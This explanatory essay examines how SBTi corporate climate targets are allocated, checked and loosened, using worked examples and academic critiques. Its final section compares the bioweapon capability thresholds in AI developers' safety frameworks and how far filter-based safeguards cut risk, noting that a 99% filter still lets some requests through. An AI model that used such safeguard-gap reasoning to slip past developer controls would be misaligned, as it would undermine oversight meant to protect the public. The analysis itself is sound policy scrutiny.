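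Step 3 works only if every company takes part, and step 4 works only if the output forecasts are right. An invented industry with two cement makers shows what happens when these conditions fail. Each makes 100 tonnes of cement. One emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement and the other 0.5, so together they emit 140 tonnes. If the end point is 0.1, and by the target year the index has fallen to 0.8 while total output is still 200 tonnes, the pathway allows 116 tonnes of CO2.

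| What happens | Dirtier firm | Cleaner firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take part and forecast correctly | 74 t | 42 t | 116 t |
| The dirtier firm takes no part and changes nothing | 90 t | 42 t | 132 t |
| The dirtier firm wins half its rival's sales, and neither forecast it | 111 t | 21 t | 132 t |
| The same shift in sales, but both forecast it; no maximum on m | 79 t | 37 t | 116 t |
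| The same shift in sales, but both forecast it; m has a maximum of 1 | 79 t | 21 t | 100 t |

When the dirtier firm stays out, the total is 16 tonnes too high, but the cleaner firm's target stays the same. A company gets the same target whether its whole industry takes part or only a tenth of it does. This keeps the method usable for a voluntary standard, since no company has to make up for a rival's inaction, but it also means no one is responsible for the excess.

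If the whole industry sells 10% more cement than forecast, emissions at the target intensities are 10% too high. The unforecast shift in sales between the two firms is harder to spot. Both firms meet their intensity targets, and total output is exactly the 200 tonnes that the pathway assumed, but emissions exceed the limit by 14% because more of the cement now comes from the dirtier works. The SBTi warned in 2015 that the sector could miss its budget even if the companies' total output matched the scenario. It recommended periodic revisions, in which companies would check whether their output had followed the forecast.

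A fast-growing company also has a reason to understate its future growth. If it forecasts only average growth, m stays at 1 and its intensity target is looser than it would be with an honest forecast.

The maximum on m removes the opposite temptation. In the 2015 version, which had no maximum, a company that expected to lose market share got a looser target. In the example, the shrinking firm could raise its intensity from 0.5 to 0.74 and still comply. With the maximum, it has to reach 0.42 however much market share it expects to lose. However, the targets no longer add up exactly. They total 100 tonnes instead of 116, because the growing firm's target has tightened and nobody receives the allowance that the shrinking firm gives up. The maximum can therefore make the total too low but never too high, though the difference is not guaranteed to be large enough to offset missing companies or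 bad forecasts.

Three other features can stop companies' targets from adding up to the industry's pathway. The proof assumes that the industry's real emissions in the base year match the pathway's, but the SBTi's pathways have tended to start below real emissions. The SBTi also lets very clean electricity generators switch to a less steep, straight-line path once their targets fall below a threshold, because a grid may need some fossil-fuel plants for security of supply, and no other generator has to make up the difference. And when a company applies the method to materials it buys, the formula leaves out m, so it does not correct for changes in how much each company buys.

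A simpler rule needs no forecasts to make company targets add up to the industry's total. For industries too mixed to have a common unit of output, the 2015 method gave every company the same percentage cut as its industry. If all the companies take part and start in the same year, their targets must sum to that total. Linear contraction also uses a common percentage, but each company starts from its own base year.

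### A carbon budget for one company

The third method, the asset decarbonization plan, lets a company cut emissions in steps instead of along a straight line or smooth curve. It suits companies whose emissions come from a few large machines, such as blast furnaces, which may run at much the same rate until they close. One version gives the company its own carbon budget, the total number of tonnes it can emit from the base year to the net-zero year. The company then schedules when to close or convert its equipment so that it stays within that total.

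For activities without an industry pathway, the SBTi calculated the budget in its November 2025 draft as the area under the linear contraction line:

*Company budget = base-year emissions × (net-zero year − base year) ÷ 2*

The manufacturer would get 100,000 × 25 ÷ 2, or 1.25 million tonnes. Where an industry has a pathway, the June draft adds up the pathway's emissions through the net-zero year. It again uses grandfathering to divide the total, so a company that produced 1% of the industry's base-year emissions gets 1% of the total.

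The manufacturer could use up its 1.25 million tonnes by running everything unchanged for twelve and a half years and then shutting it all down at once. Its 2030 target would then be a 0% cut. The SBTi notes that the 2030 figure can be anything as long as the company's total emissions stay within the budget. The main safeguard is that companies using this method must also set a long-term target for 2050 or earlier.

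The draft's budget examples need revision. In one, a company's lorries emit 50 tonnes a year, and the draft calculates their budget until 2050 as 0.01% of 500,000 tonnes, which it gives as 5,000 tonnes. The correct product is 50 tonnes, which would cover only one year's emissions. Neither budget is plausible, since 5,000 tonnes would last a century at the current rate and the straight-line formula would give 625 tonnes. In another example, a steelmaker gets 150,000 tonnes for its vehicles until 2050, but its plan has them still emitting 120,000 tonnes in 2030 alone.

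The other version of the method uses deadlines instead of a budget. Each piece of equipment has to close or stop emitting by the earliest of three dates: the end of its working life, the phase-out date in the industry's pathway, or the company's net-zero year. The steelmaker emits 8.2 million tonnes a year, and none of its furnaces reaches a deadline before 2033. Its 2030 target in the draft is 1.7% below 2025 emissions. The correct figure is 0.4%, because an addition error in the draft leaves out 100,000 tonnes when the furnaces are sorted into groups.

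The steelmaker's plan would lead to lower total emissions than a straight line to zero in 2050, even though it cuts emissions by only 0.4% by 2030, when the straight line would require 20%. If the furnaces and their associated equipment run at today's rate until they close in 2033, 2038 and 2040, they will emit about 88 million tonnes from 2025 onwards, compared with the 100 million that the straight line would allow. But almost every cut comes after 2030, so meeting the 2030 target would provide very little evidence that the steelmaker will close its furnaces on time.

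The company with the lorries has the reverse problem. It also owns coal and gas generators, and its 2030 target is an impressive 30% cut. Nearly all of the cut comes from three coal generators that were already due to close in 2028. Before 2030, the plan requires the company to do little more than not replace them with new coal plants. To judge either target, an outsider would have to read the closure schedule and ask what the company would have done without the target.

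According to the SBTi, the asset plan keeps the budget logic of the method it dropped. But that logic applies only from the base year onwards, and the progress check still measures emissions in the target year, not the running total. Suppose the manufacturer emits 100,000 tonnes every year until 2030, as its plan allows. It will then have used 500,000 tonnes of its budget and have 750,000 left. The formula has no term for that balance, so if the manufacturer applied it again with 2030 as the new base year, it would get a budget of 1 million tonnes.

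## How much of the climate benchmark is science and how much is choice?

Climate science can estimate how much CO2 the world has left to emit, but it can't determine what share one steelmaker should get. Every formula for company targets therefore contains an allocation rule, and people have to choose the rule on other grounds, such as fairness or cost. Most of the formulas draw on three principles.

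Grandfathering, the rule behind linear contraction, keeps each company's share of emissions as it is now. The argument for it is practical, since companies need time to rebuild plants such as steelworks. The drawback is that the heaviest emitters get the largest allowances.

Convergence allows every company in an industry the same emissions per unit of output. It treats two identical tonnes of steel alike, but if it applied immediately, older plants would have to make enormous emissions cuts.

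Economic contribution divides emissions in proportion to value added, which is a company's sales minus the goods and services it buys from others. Emissions then go where they produce the most economic value. But a company can increase its value added just by raising its prices.

### One total, four sets of targets

Suppose two firms each make 100 units of the same product a year. The older firm emits 80 tonnes a year and the newer one 40. The newer firm charges more, so it accounts for three-quarters of their combined value added. In ten years, the pathway allows the two firms a combined 60 tonnes a year, half of today's 120, and neither firm's production changes over that time.

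| Allocation rule | Older firm's target | Newer firm's target |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 40 t (50% cut) | 20 t (50% cut) |
| Immediate convergence | 30 t (62.5% cut) | 30 t (25% cut) |
| Economic contribution | 15 t (81% cut) | 45 t (12.5% increase) |
| Grandfathering, adjusted for growth in value added | 34 t (57% cut) | 26 t (36% cut) |

The last row assumes that the newer firm's value added grows by half while the older firm's stays the same. Every row totals 60 tonnes, so all four sets of targets fit the pathway equally well, and either firm could describe any of its four numbers as science-based.

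The SDA blends grandfathering with convergence, but companies converge so late that for most of the period the result is close to the top row.

### Seven methods and one global total

Companies could once choose from many formulas for setting climate targets. Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021), in *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, compared seven of them. They modeled a simplified world economy of eight typical companies that differed in traits such as growth rate and starting emissions intensity, and calculated each company's target under each method. They then added up the companies' emissions over time and compared the total with the amount allowed under the global pathway.

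The two amounts usually differed, whether the companies all used one method or a mix. In some cases, the shape of the global pathway and the choice of companies in the model economy affected the size of the gap and even whether it was an excess or a shortfall.

*Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* (Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues, 2022), a later review, reports that the 2021 study found six allocation principles across the seven methods. A single method could combine up to four, and all seven used grandfathering. The review also reports that total emissions would go well over the limit if every company picked the method that gave it the easiest target. In the two-firm example, the older firm would choose grandfathering and claim 40 tonnes, the newer one would choose economic contribution and claim 45, and together they would emit 85 tonnes instead of 60.

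The SBTi replied in a published comment. Chang, Farsan and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on 'From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments'*, made four objections:

1. The study did not separate allocation that happens inside a climate scenario, such as the split between industries, from allocation by the company formula.

2. It tested a version of linear contraction that the SBTi does not use.

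3. Dividing emissions by economic growth gives results that conflict with published climate scenarios.

4. The study looked like a general evaluation of the methods but relied almost entirely on one characteristic, whether emissions added up to the global total.

Bjørn (2022) accepted much of this in *Reply to Comment on 'From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments'*. The reply called the distinction between scenario and formula useful, acknowledged that the study's title might have suggested a broader evaluation, and noted that the SBTi had now made clear that it applied linear contraction only from 2020 to 2035. An earlier SBTi manual had also encouraged companies to set targets up to 2050.

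The two sides still disagreed about growth. The SBTi had asked why a slow-growing company should have to cut emissions faster than a fast-growing one. Bjørn answered that the SDA has a similar effect, because a company that produces more gets a larger allowance, and published examples include hypothetical companies whose emissions rise under it. The SBTi had also treated value-added growth of around 9% a year as typical for a large company. That is hard to believe, since the value added of all the companies in a country roughly equals its GDP.

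The objection to the SDA has weakened since then, because the end-point intensity for an industry such as cement is now so low that extra output gives a company almost no extra allowance.

Better climate data would not have settled which principle is fairer. Bjørn warned that academics' frequent use of a principle doesn't show that the public supports it. The review found no academic consensus on what a good method must do, or on whether companies should be able to choose their method. By then the SBTi recommended only two of the seven methods for scope 1 and 2 emissions, which left companies fewer to choose from. But companies did not have to disclose which one they had used, so outsiders could not tell whether they had picked the easier one.

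### Strict budgets for twenty companies

Another way to keep company targets within the total is to give each company a fixed carbon budget and hold it to that. Rekker, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring corporate Paris Compliance using a strict science-based approach*, did this for the ten largest electricity generators in Australia and ten cement makers from various countries. They used the SDA with three changes. Every company had the same base year, 2014, when the underlying International Energy Agency pathway starts. They replaced forecasts of market share with actual figures as they became available. A company that emitted too much in one year had to make up for it later with faster cuts.

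The pathway gives a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C, so it is less demanding than a 1.5°C pathway. Even so, 19 of the 20 companies had already emitted more than it allowed them.

The exception was Engie, which had closed all its Australian coal plants at the start of 2017. Those plants had made up more than 70% of its generation there in 2016. AGL, the country's largest electricity company, had emitted 57 million tonnes more than its allowance by 2021, an excess of 20%. Rekker and colleagues assumed that AGL would run its plants until their announced closing dates and then replace them with zero-carbon power. On that assumption, it would use up its budget in 2030.

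Delay made AGL's position much worse. If it had started to correct its course in 2022, it would have had to decarbonise 1.77 times as fast as if it had followed the pathway from 2014. If it waited until 2027, that would rise to 4.14 times as fast. The cement makers were somewhat closer to their pathways, but all ten were on course to use up their budgets by 2046.

The paper's method is only partly science, despite its title. Rekker and colleagues explain that matching a company's base year to the start of the pathway is arithmetic, because otherwise nobody counts the emissions in between. They describe requiring the pathway itself to start in 2015 or earlier as "an ethical and fairness condition". They also acknowledge that the SDA involves grandfathering. The grandfathering makes their finding stronger for the dirtiest generators, because immediate convergence would give them even smaller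 budgets.

SBTi's *Response to Nature Communications paper* (2022) welcomed the study but rejected a common base year, because many companies had no reliable emissions data for 2015 and many had since merged or sold off parts of their business. The SBTi also kept its five-year review, because revising targets every year would take so much time and money that many companies would not take part.

These are good practical reasons, although Rekker and colleagues have a rule for mergers, which treats the combined company as if it had been one firm since the base year. The SBTi also objected that an early base year lets companies that have already made large cuts set lower targets. Rekker and colleagues want this, because otherwise companies that acted early would have to make up for those that did not. Whether past cuts should count is a question of fairness, but past emissions still have to be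 subtracted from someone's allowance.

### New firms and growing firms

A fixed budget for every existing company leaves nothing for companies that don't exist yet. Robiou du Pont, Rogelj and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in company targets in *Corporate emissions targets and the neglect of future innovators* (2024). A country's fair share of emissions is a claim on behalf of its people. Companies merge, go bankrupt and lose customers to competitors, yet a formula that reserves emissions for them until 2050 assumes they will survive.

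In *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action*, Dunning imagines a solar panel maker that finds a more efficient production method ten years from now. It would have to emit more as it expands, but incumbents' targets would already have used up the carbon budget. Robiou du Pont and colleagues compare this with the early years of the EU's emissions trading system, when companies got free permits based on their past emissions. That weakened the incentive to innovate and amounted to a subsidy for polluters.

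In the two-firm example, a third firm might arrive and make 50 units while emitting only 10 tonnes. Grandfathering has already given the first two firms all 60 tonnes, so the total rises to 70 if they use their full allowances. But if the newcomer takes its 50 sales from the older firm, that firm's emissions fall from 40 tonnes to 20, and the total is only 50. A newcomer that appears to exceed the budget can therefore reduce emissions, depending on whose sales it replaces, and a target in tonnes for each firm does not capture this difference.

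One possible fix is to hold back part of the total. Andreas Hoepner, who co-wrote the Science paper, told Responsible Investor (*IPCC scientists say SBTi approach not sufficient to meet net-zero targets*) that the EU's Climate Transition Benchmarks for investment funds leave 30% of the carbon budget for future innovators. In the example, that would reserve 18 tonnes and raise the cut for both existing firms from 50% to 65%. The newcomer would then have enough, though the 30% figure is itself a choice.

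Intensity targets treat new and growing firms better, but they don't limit total emissions. Carbon Trust's *Grow to Zero* (2025), a white paper from a climate consultancy, examines an SBTi target for scope 3 emissions that requires companies to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 7% a year. If a company's output grows by 10% a year, including inflation, its emissions rise 25.5% between 2020 and 2030 even though it meets the target every year. If output grows by 20% a year, emissions almost triple. Emissions rise whenever output grows faster than about 7.5% a year.

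Carbon Trust has the opposite complaint about the SDA, which it considers too hard on growing firms and too easy on dirty ones. It tested the SBTi's method for road freight, an industry that grows by about 4% a year. A haulier with 14 times the average starting intensity had to cut its intensity by only about 36% by 2030, compared with 23% for one at roughly half the average. Growth mattered far more:

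| Company's annual growth | Required cut in intensity by 2030 | Resulting change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 40% | 7% increase |
| 15% | 64% | 46% increase |
| 25% | 75% | 133% increase |

The last column follows from the other two. A haulier that grows by 25% a year carries more than nine times as much freight after ten years, so its emissions more than double even after a 75% cut in intensity. The SDA therefore restricts growth less than the percentages suggest. Meeting the target is still technically very demanding, because the pathway already assumes that the whole industry adopts the available clean technology, and the haulier has to cut its intensity faster than that.

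Carbon Trust also gives reasons for that steepness. Growing companies buy new equipment anyway and often have better access to capital, so they can switch to electric lorries sooner. The SBTi's adjustment for market share also keeps the industry's total emissions within its budget. If growing firms got easier targets, others would need tougher ones, and Carbon Trust would have companies with high starting intensities make up the difference. This proposal is reasonable and would move the SDA away from grandfathering and towards convergence, but the carbon budget does not require it.

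Sector methods correct some of the unfairness of requiring the same percentage cut from every company. They allow for the fact that cement is harder to clean up than electricity, and they don't hold a firm with growing sales to a limit in tonnes that its sales alone would make impossible to meet. Robiou du Pont and colleagues accept that emissions intensity is a useful measure of good practice. But they conclude that no company can show it is in line with 1.5°C from its emissions target alone, and that governments need to limit emissions across whole markets, for example with carbon prices.

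### What generic targets claim

A common rule can also be too easy for the companies that could cut emissions the most. Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues (2024), in *Science-based targets miss the mark*, argue that a global average is a poor guide to what an individual company should do. Suppose the world has to halve its emissions, and half of those emissions come from companies that can cut only 30%. The other companies then have to cut 70%. If they stop at the "science-based" 50%, total emissions fall by only 40%.

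Most companies with 1.5°C targets from the SBTi can probably afford to do more than the global average. In June 2024, almost 90% of them were in advanced economies and fewer than 1% were in Africa. Reisinger and colleagues argue that, for companies like these, a target that only matches the global average would be insufficient. They make a similar point about pathways that put emissions cuts where they are cheapest, because the people who ought to pay for those cuts may be elsewhere.

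They also object to the date in "net zero by 2050". In the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways, CO2 reaches net zero in the early 2050s, but greenhouse gases as a whole get there around 2070 at the earliest, and in some pathways never. Requiring every company to reach net zero for all gases by 2050 is therefore stricter than the pathways. This makes little difference to a power company, which emits mostly CO2, but it could be unrealistic for a farming business that emits a lot of methane, and the business might give up on targets altogether.

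The steeper pathway for advanced economies in the SBTi's June 2026 draft addresses part of the criticism about averages, but mainly for scope 3. Under linear contraction, a factory in Germany and one in Kenya still face the same percentage cut in direct emissions if they share a base year and net-zero year.

Reisinger and colleagues would replace the single rule with a range of options and require each company to disclose and justify its choice. They concede that universal rules make it harder for companies to argue for special treatment, and that companies might exploit the extra freedom.

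That risk is the main reason to keep a common rule. In *Balancing simplicity and complexity through corporate emissions benchmarking*, Rekker, Axelsson and colleagues (2025) expect companies to choose whatever lets them do the least while looking ambitious, and they say this happened when companies reported on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They would let companies choose from a short list of approved methods, but only if the results stay within the carbon budget. Several of them, including Anders Bjørn, who led the 2021 comparison of methods, have served on SBTi advisory groups, although they criticise the SBTi for opaque targets and for not showing how those targets preserve the budget.

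There is some evidence that an imperfect outside standard is better than none. Bjørn and colleagues describe a study by Freiberg and others in which companies with science-based targets reported investing 63% more in emissions cuts than similar companies without them. Companies that set more ambitious targets without the outside standard did not invest more than companies with weaker targets. But companies volunteer for the SBTi, so the ones that joined may already have been more committed.

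Much of the dispute is about the word "science". Andersen, Ishii and colleagues (2020) argue in *Defining 'science-based targets'* that targets in policy and business are "socio-political choices" but can still be science-based. One of them, Cynthia Cummis, later co-wrote the SBTi's comment on Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews. On this view, a company can say that its target fits a scientific estimate of the global limit, but not that science determined its particular share.

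### What the total can rule out

Under the four rules in the table, the older firm could defend any target from 15 to 40 tonnes. A target of 50 tonnes, a cut of 37.5%, would fail under all four, so an outsider could call it too weak without deciding which rule is fairest. Whether a target of 35 tonnes is enough would depend on the rule, because it passes only under grandfathering.

The range of 15 to 40 tonnes also depends on which rules people are willing to consider. The pathway itself only limits the two firms to a combined 60 tonnes, so the older firm could keep emitting 50 tonnes if the newer one agreed to emit only 10.

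## What does a validator's approval establish in 2026?

The SBTi has already chosen the allocation rules, and a validator checks a company's target against them, so a company can call its target "science-based" without settling which rule is fairest. Version 2.0 of the SBTi's standard doesn't take effect until 1 February 2027, so no company has had a target approved under it. The closest thing to a trial was a mock validation of 52 companies that the SBTi ran in late 2025, using a draft of the standard.

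Suppose the manufacturer applies in February 2027. It emits 100,000 tonnes a year directly, its suppliers and customers emit another 400,000, and its latest complete emissions count is for 2025.

### From the emissions count to the decision

The manufacturer is in a high-income country and emits more than 10,000 tonnes, so it falls in the category with more requirements. (Companies that extract fossil fuels generally can't apply, because the SBTi hasn't finished a method for them.) The manufacturer's board has to approve the targets and a transition plan, which lists the measures the company intends to take and what they depend on. The validator confirms that the plan has the required parts, but doesn't judge whether it would work.

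The validator relies on an outside auditor for the emissions count. The auditor has to give the 2025 figures "limited assurance", a lighter form of audit. SBTi says that neither it nor the validator independently verifies the data. If the manufacturer's true emissions were 90,000 tonnes, the validator could approve a 2030 target of 80,000 tonnes when it should have been 72,000.

The company then chooses its methods, starting with the three already described for direct emissions. For purchased electricity, it can cut emissions or raise the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. For its suppliers and customers, it can promise to cut the tonnes emitted, to increase the share of suppliers or customers with their own climate targets, or to meet a set of narrower targets for particular activities.

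The validator then checks the target's ambition against criterion C9.6, which requires targets to meet "performance levels aligned with eligible net-zero pathways for the relevant year". This is the only step in the process where the validator judges whether a target is adequate. Under linear contraction, the required level for 2030 is 80,000 tonnes, so the manufacturer's original 10% target fails and a 20% target passes. Other criteria determine which emissions a target must cover, but not how far the company must cut them.

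A validator's approval establishes only that a company's target meets the SBTi's standard. The SBTi decided how steep the pathway should be and whether 2050 was early enough when it wrote the standard, so the validator doesn't assess either. A company that promises 30% gets no higher grade for doing more than the minimum. The SBTi recommends that companies able to move faster set harder targets, and that those in high-income countries aim for net zero well before 2050, but a company can pass without following either recommendation.

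The required level also depends on the method. Under the draft asset plan, the manufacturer would have to publish its transition plan straight away, but it could run its equipment unchanged until 2030 and still stay within its carbon budget. A validator who rejects 90,000 tonnes under linear contraction could approve 90,000, or even 100,000, under an asset plan. Keeping emissions flat may be sensible for a company whose boilers have years left in them, but because the methods differ, an outsider can't tell from an approval alone how much the company has promised to cut by 2030.

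### What the SBTi says approval doesn't mean

In footnote 24 of its standard, mentioned earlier, the SBTi says alignment means only that a target is consistent with the scientific trajectories it used "at the time of target setting". Alignment doesn't guarantee that a sector or the whole economy will reach net zero, which depends on factors beyond any single company's control.

That is true, since no manufacturer can take the world to net zero by itself. But the footnote doesn't address whether the world would get there if every company met an approved target, and the target formulas can't guarantee that it would. The approval does establish that the manufacturer's target meets the SBTi's minimum for the method it chose, assuming its emissions figures are right.

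### A benchmark for a world that passes 1.5°C

The SBTi now describes its mission as contributing to efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C "by the end of the century", which allows for overshoot before then. The 1.5°C carbon budget is almost gone, so a standard that ruled out overshoot would have to require companies to stop almost all emissions by the early 2030s.

If the whole world's CO2 emissions followed the straight line that the new rules permit for the manufacturer, from 42 billion tonnes in 2025 to zero in 2050, total emissions after 2025 would be roughly 500 billion tonnes. That is nearly four times the remaining 1.5°C budget and close to the Global Carbon Project's budget for 1.7°C.

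Company targets cover very little of the carbon removal needed to bring temperatures back down to 1.5°C. From 2035, the SBTi will require large companies to support removals equal to at least 1% of their ongoing emissions. If emissions from the manufacturer and its value chain fell in a straight line to their 2050 levels, they would be about 316,000 tonnes in 2035, and the manufacturer would have to support the removal of about 3,200 tonnes.

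In its FAQ, the SBTi gives two reasons why the standard is still science-based. The first is that net zero by 2050 is consistent with 1.5°C by the end of the century. But an end date doesn't limit total emissions, as the example of the late starter showed. The second is that the SBTi consulted widely, tested the draft and had an independent council review it. Those are good practices, but they can't show that the resulting cuts are large enough.

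The phrase "best efforts" has caused more argument. Companies must use every measure within their control and explain what got in the way. If they do, they can miss a target and still set a new one. Francesco Starace, who chairs the SBTi, defends this in the standard's foreword. He writes that companies set targets in good faith, then ran into technologies that weren't available at scale and suppliers they couldn't control. He argues that if the standard ignored these barriers, it would serve companies and the transition less well than it should. According to SBTi, this approach already applies to targets set under Version 1.

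Missing an approved target doesn't make that target inadequate, but it affects the next approval, because the company has to use its latest year of emissions as the new baseline.

| | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 | Target for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer meets every target | 80,000 t | 60,000 t | 40,000 t |
| Manufacturer stays at 100,000 t throughout | 80,000 t | 75,000 t | 66,700 t |

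The required yearly cut rises after each miss, from 4,000 tonnes to 5,000 and then 6,700. Even so, the company that has done nothing gets the larger allowance, and all of its targets would pass the ambition check. The SBTi plans to publish a separate assurance manual that sets minimum progress criteria for companies seeking a second approval. How often a company can miss its target and get a new one approved will depend on those criteria.

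Jessica Nicol, an analyst at Zero Carbon Analytics, calls best efforts a loophole, partly because nobody assesses whether a target is feasible when the company sets it (OneStop ESG, *SBTi's Updated Net-Zero Standard Splits Business Over Ambition Versus Dilution*). A validator who considered feasibility might start approving smaller cuts for companies that find cutting hard, which is a good reason to keep it out of the ambition check. But a company can then win approval for a target it never expected to reach. As a partial safeguard, the SBTi requires applicants to list in advance what could stop them from reaching it.

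### Looser in some places, tighter in others

Version 2.0 is weaker than its predecessor in some respects but not all. The comparison below draws on SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) and *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an assessment by NewClimate researchers Hans and Mooldijk (2026).

| Rule | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct emissions and purchased electricity | One combined target | Separate targets, each with full coverage | Tighter |
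| Length of near-term targets | 5–10 years | 5 years | Tighter |
| Scope 3 emissions that a near-term target must cover | About two-thirds | Every category that makes up at least 5%, with some exclusions | Tighter for most companies |
| Scope 3 targets to cut emissions intensity by 7% a year | Allowed | Removed | Tighter |
| Emissions from customers' use of products | No special exception | Companies can apply to leave them out of near-term targets | Looser |
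| Maximum residual emissions | 5–10% in most sectors | No general maximum; depends on the pathway | Possibly looser |
| Net-zero target | Mandatory | Optional | Looser on paper |

Separate targets stop a company from hiding slow progress on its boilers behind a quick purchase of clean electricity. Removing the 7% method also closes the gap that Carbon Trust found for fast-growing companies. The SBTi explains that it had no science-based pathway to support the method. Validators had approved targets that used the method before it was removed.

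Making the net-zero target optional is a smaller change than it looks, because companies could already get near-term targets approved without promising net zero, under a separate set of criteria that Version 2.0 replaces. Hans (2026), in *Intent to integrity*, counts more than 2,600 approved net-zero targets under the earlier standard, while over 11,000 companies have approved targets of some kind. Net zero was therefore optional in practice for about three-quarters of them. Esther Finidori, chief sustainability officer at Schneider Electric, told OneStop ESG that nobody can credibly model emissions out to 2050 and that five-year targets are what drive companies to act.

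The wider choice of scope 3 targets is a bigger concern. If the manufacturer chooses a target in tonnes, it has to cut its 400,000 tonnes in a straight line to about a tenth of that by 2050, which means an 18% cut, to 328,000 tonnes, by 2030. It can instead promise that a growing share of its direct suppliers will be "in transition", which mainly means having science-based targets of their own. Those suppliers also pursue their targets on a best-efforts basis, so the manufacturer could meet its 2030 target while its suppliers emit as much as they do now. However, the SBTi says suppliers will eventually have to show measurable progress to keep their status.

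Version 1.3.1 also allowed targets for engaging suppliers, but Version 2.0 adds several more options that don't count tonnes of emissions, such as the share of products sold that are low-carbon. Targets of this kind lack the common unit that an adequacy benchmark needs. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that supplier and customer targets reduce emissions, and they call for research on whether they do. The consultancy Earth Action warned, when the standard was still a draft, that such targets can obscure the link to a defined carbon budget.

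### Shein, H&M and the meaning of a pass

Hans and Mooldijk welcome much of the new standard but argue that it allows so much flexibility that approvals will be hard to compare. Similar companies could set very different kinds of targets and receive the same validation. They cite an example from the old version, under which the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein and its competitor H&M both received a 1.5°C validation.

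H&M aims to cut emissions by 56% by 2030 and has promised to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein has promised this only for its own operations, although about 95% of its emissions come from its value chain. Shein's 2030 target would let its emissions more than double from their 2021 level.

The companies differ on renewable electricity mostly in how they plan to meet their targets, which an ambition check isn't meant to measure. The doubling is more troubling, because it shows that a company can promise a real cut from its base year and still emit far more than it used to if it grew quickly before that year. Version 2.0 doesn't prevent this, because it requires every company to start from its most recent figures.

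Better disclosure should help analysts distinguish a company like Shein from one like H&M, because companies will have to publish their method, pathway, base-year values and target values. It won't help a shopper or investor who sees only that both companies passed. Hans, who sits on the SBTi's expert group on scope 3, wrote in July that the standard raises the minimum but not the top level of ambition, and proposed a separate "gold standard" for the leaders.

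A body with the same temperature goal can also judge companies much more harshly than a validator does. NewClimate and Carbon Market Watch assessed 20 multinationals, many of which had targets validated by the SBTi or similar initiatives, and found that none had credibly committed to a 1.5°C-compatible transition of its core business.

Other reactions have been mixed. WWF, which helped develop the SBTi, said the new version gives companies more flexibility while keeping its scientific integrity. SBTi chief executive David Kennedy said it reflects "the way the world actually is", according to OneStop ESG. One critic quoted by Trellis summarised it as "Do your best for the next nine years". Green Earth identifies him as Tommy Ricketts, chief executive of BeZero, which rates carbon credits and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules on buying them. Ricketts also objects that the SBTi,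 without formal regulatory oversight, is setting carbon strategy for what he estimates is a quarter of global emissions.

### Who can change the benchmark

The SBTi didn't need any government's permission to revise its standard. It held two public consultations before its Technical Council approved Version 2.0 on 8 May 2026 and its trustees adopted it on 21 May. The second consultation drew 915 survey responses, 75% of them from industry, the sector that has to meet the standard. Civil society sent 8% and academia 3%, and 86% of respondents were in high-income countries.

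SBTi describes decisions that went against the majority of consultation respondents, both to make its rules weaker than they wanted and to make them stricter. In the second consultation, 86% supported public disclosure of companies' net-zero ambitions. SBTi dropped the idea after lawyers warned that companies could face greenwashing claims and some respondents said that public scrutiny might deter applicants. It also rejected a plan, backed by 64%, that would have let companies balance some of their residual fossil CO2 with short-lived storage, such as forests. Experts and lawyers had objected to the plan, and SBTi now requires storage that can last for centuries.

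Fear of losing companies also influenced the SBTi's timetable for carbon removal. Most of the experts it consulted preferred to start the requirement in 2030, but 45% of the companies that answered said that date would put them off or make them less interested or ready. The SBTi then chose 2035. Its own executive leadership proposed the exception for customers' use of products, which could cover most of the emissions of a company that makes petrol-driven machines.

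A voluntary body has good reason to think this way, because a strict standard that few companies adopt might cut emissions less than a milder one that thousands follow. But what each company has to promise then depends partly on how many are willing to join, which has nothing to do with how much CO2 the world can still emit. Validators will approve targets under both versions until the end of January 2028, and the SBTi has to review the new one within five years. Companies approved in 2024, 2027 and 2032 could each have passed a different test and all call their targets science-based. Whoever controls an outside benchmark can loosen it without renaming it, so its value depends partly on who they are and how much they need the companies measured against it.

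## Do capability thresholds show that an AI developer's safeguards are enough?

The basic rule in a frontier safety framework is that if a model reaches capability C, the developer applies safeguards S. AI developers write these frameworks themselves, judge whether their own models have reached a threshold, and can change the thresholds later. The SBTi is at least separate from the companies it measures.

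In the earlier example, a developer adds safeguards once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Suppose the safeguards are filters that block 99% of dangerous requests. If people make 1,000 such requests a year, ten get through even when the filters work as promised, so the safeguards are enough only if ten is acceptable. By following this rule, the developer assumes that the remaining risk is low enough. An outsider judging the safeguards has to find the reasons for that assumption.

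### Biological weapons in the frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The latest, Version 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as current in early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework. Both companies have a lower and a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

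| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintains "ASL-3" protections, including filters, access controls, constant testing of the filters, and security against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | Extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advises policymakers on early detection |
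| OpenAI, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Puts safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human help | Also puts safeguards in place during development |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds, the lower concerning amateurs with known weapons and the higher concerning experts with new ones. Neither company gives a calculation that links a threshold to its safeguards. For the lower threshold, Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects its protections to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands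 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition doesn't cover how likely that harm may be.

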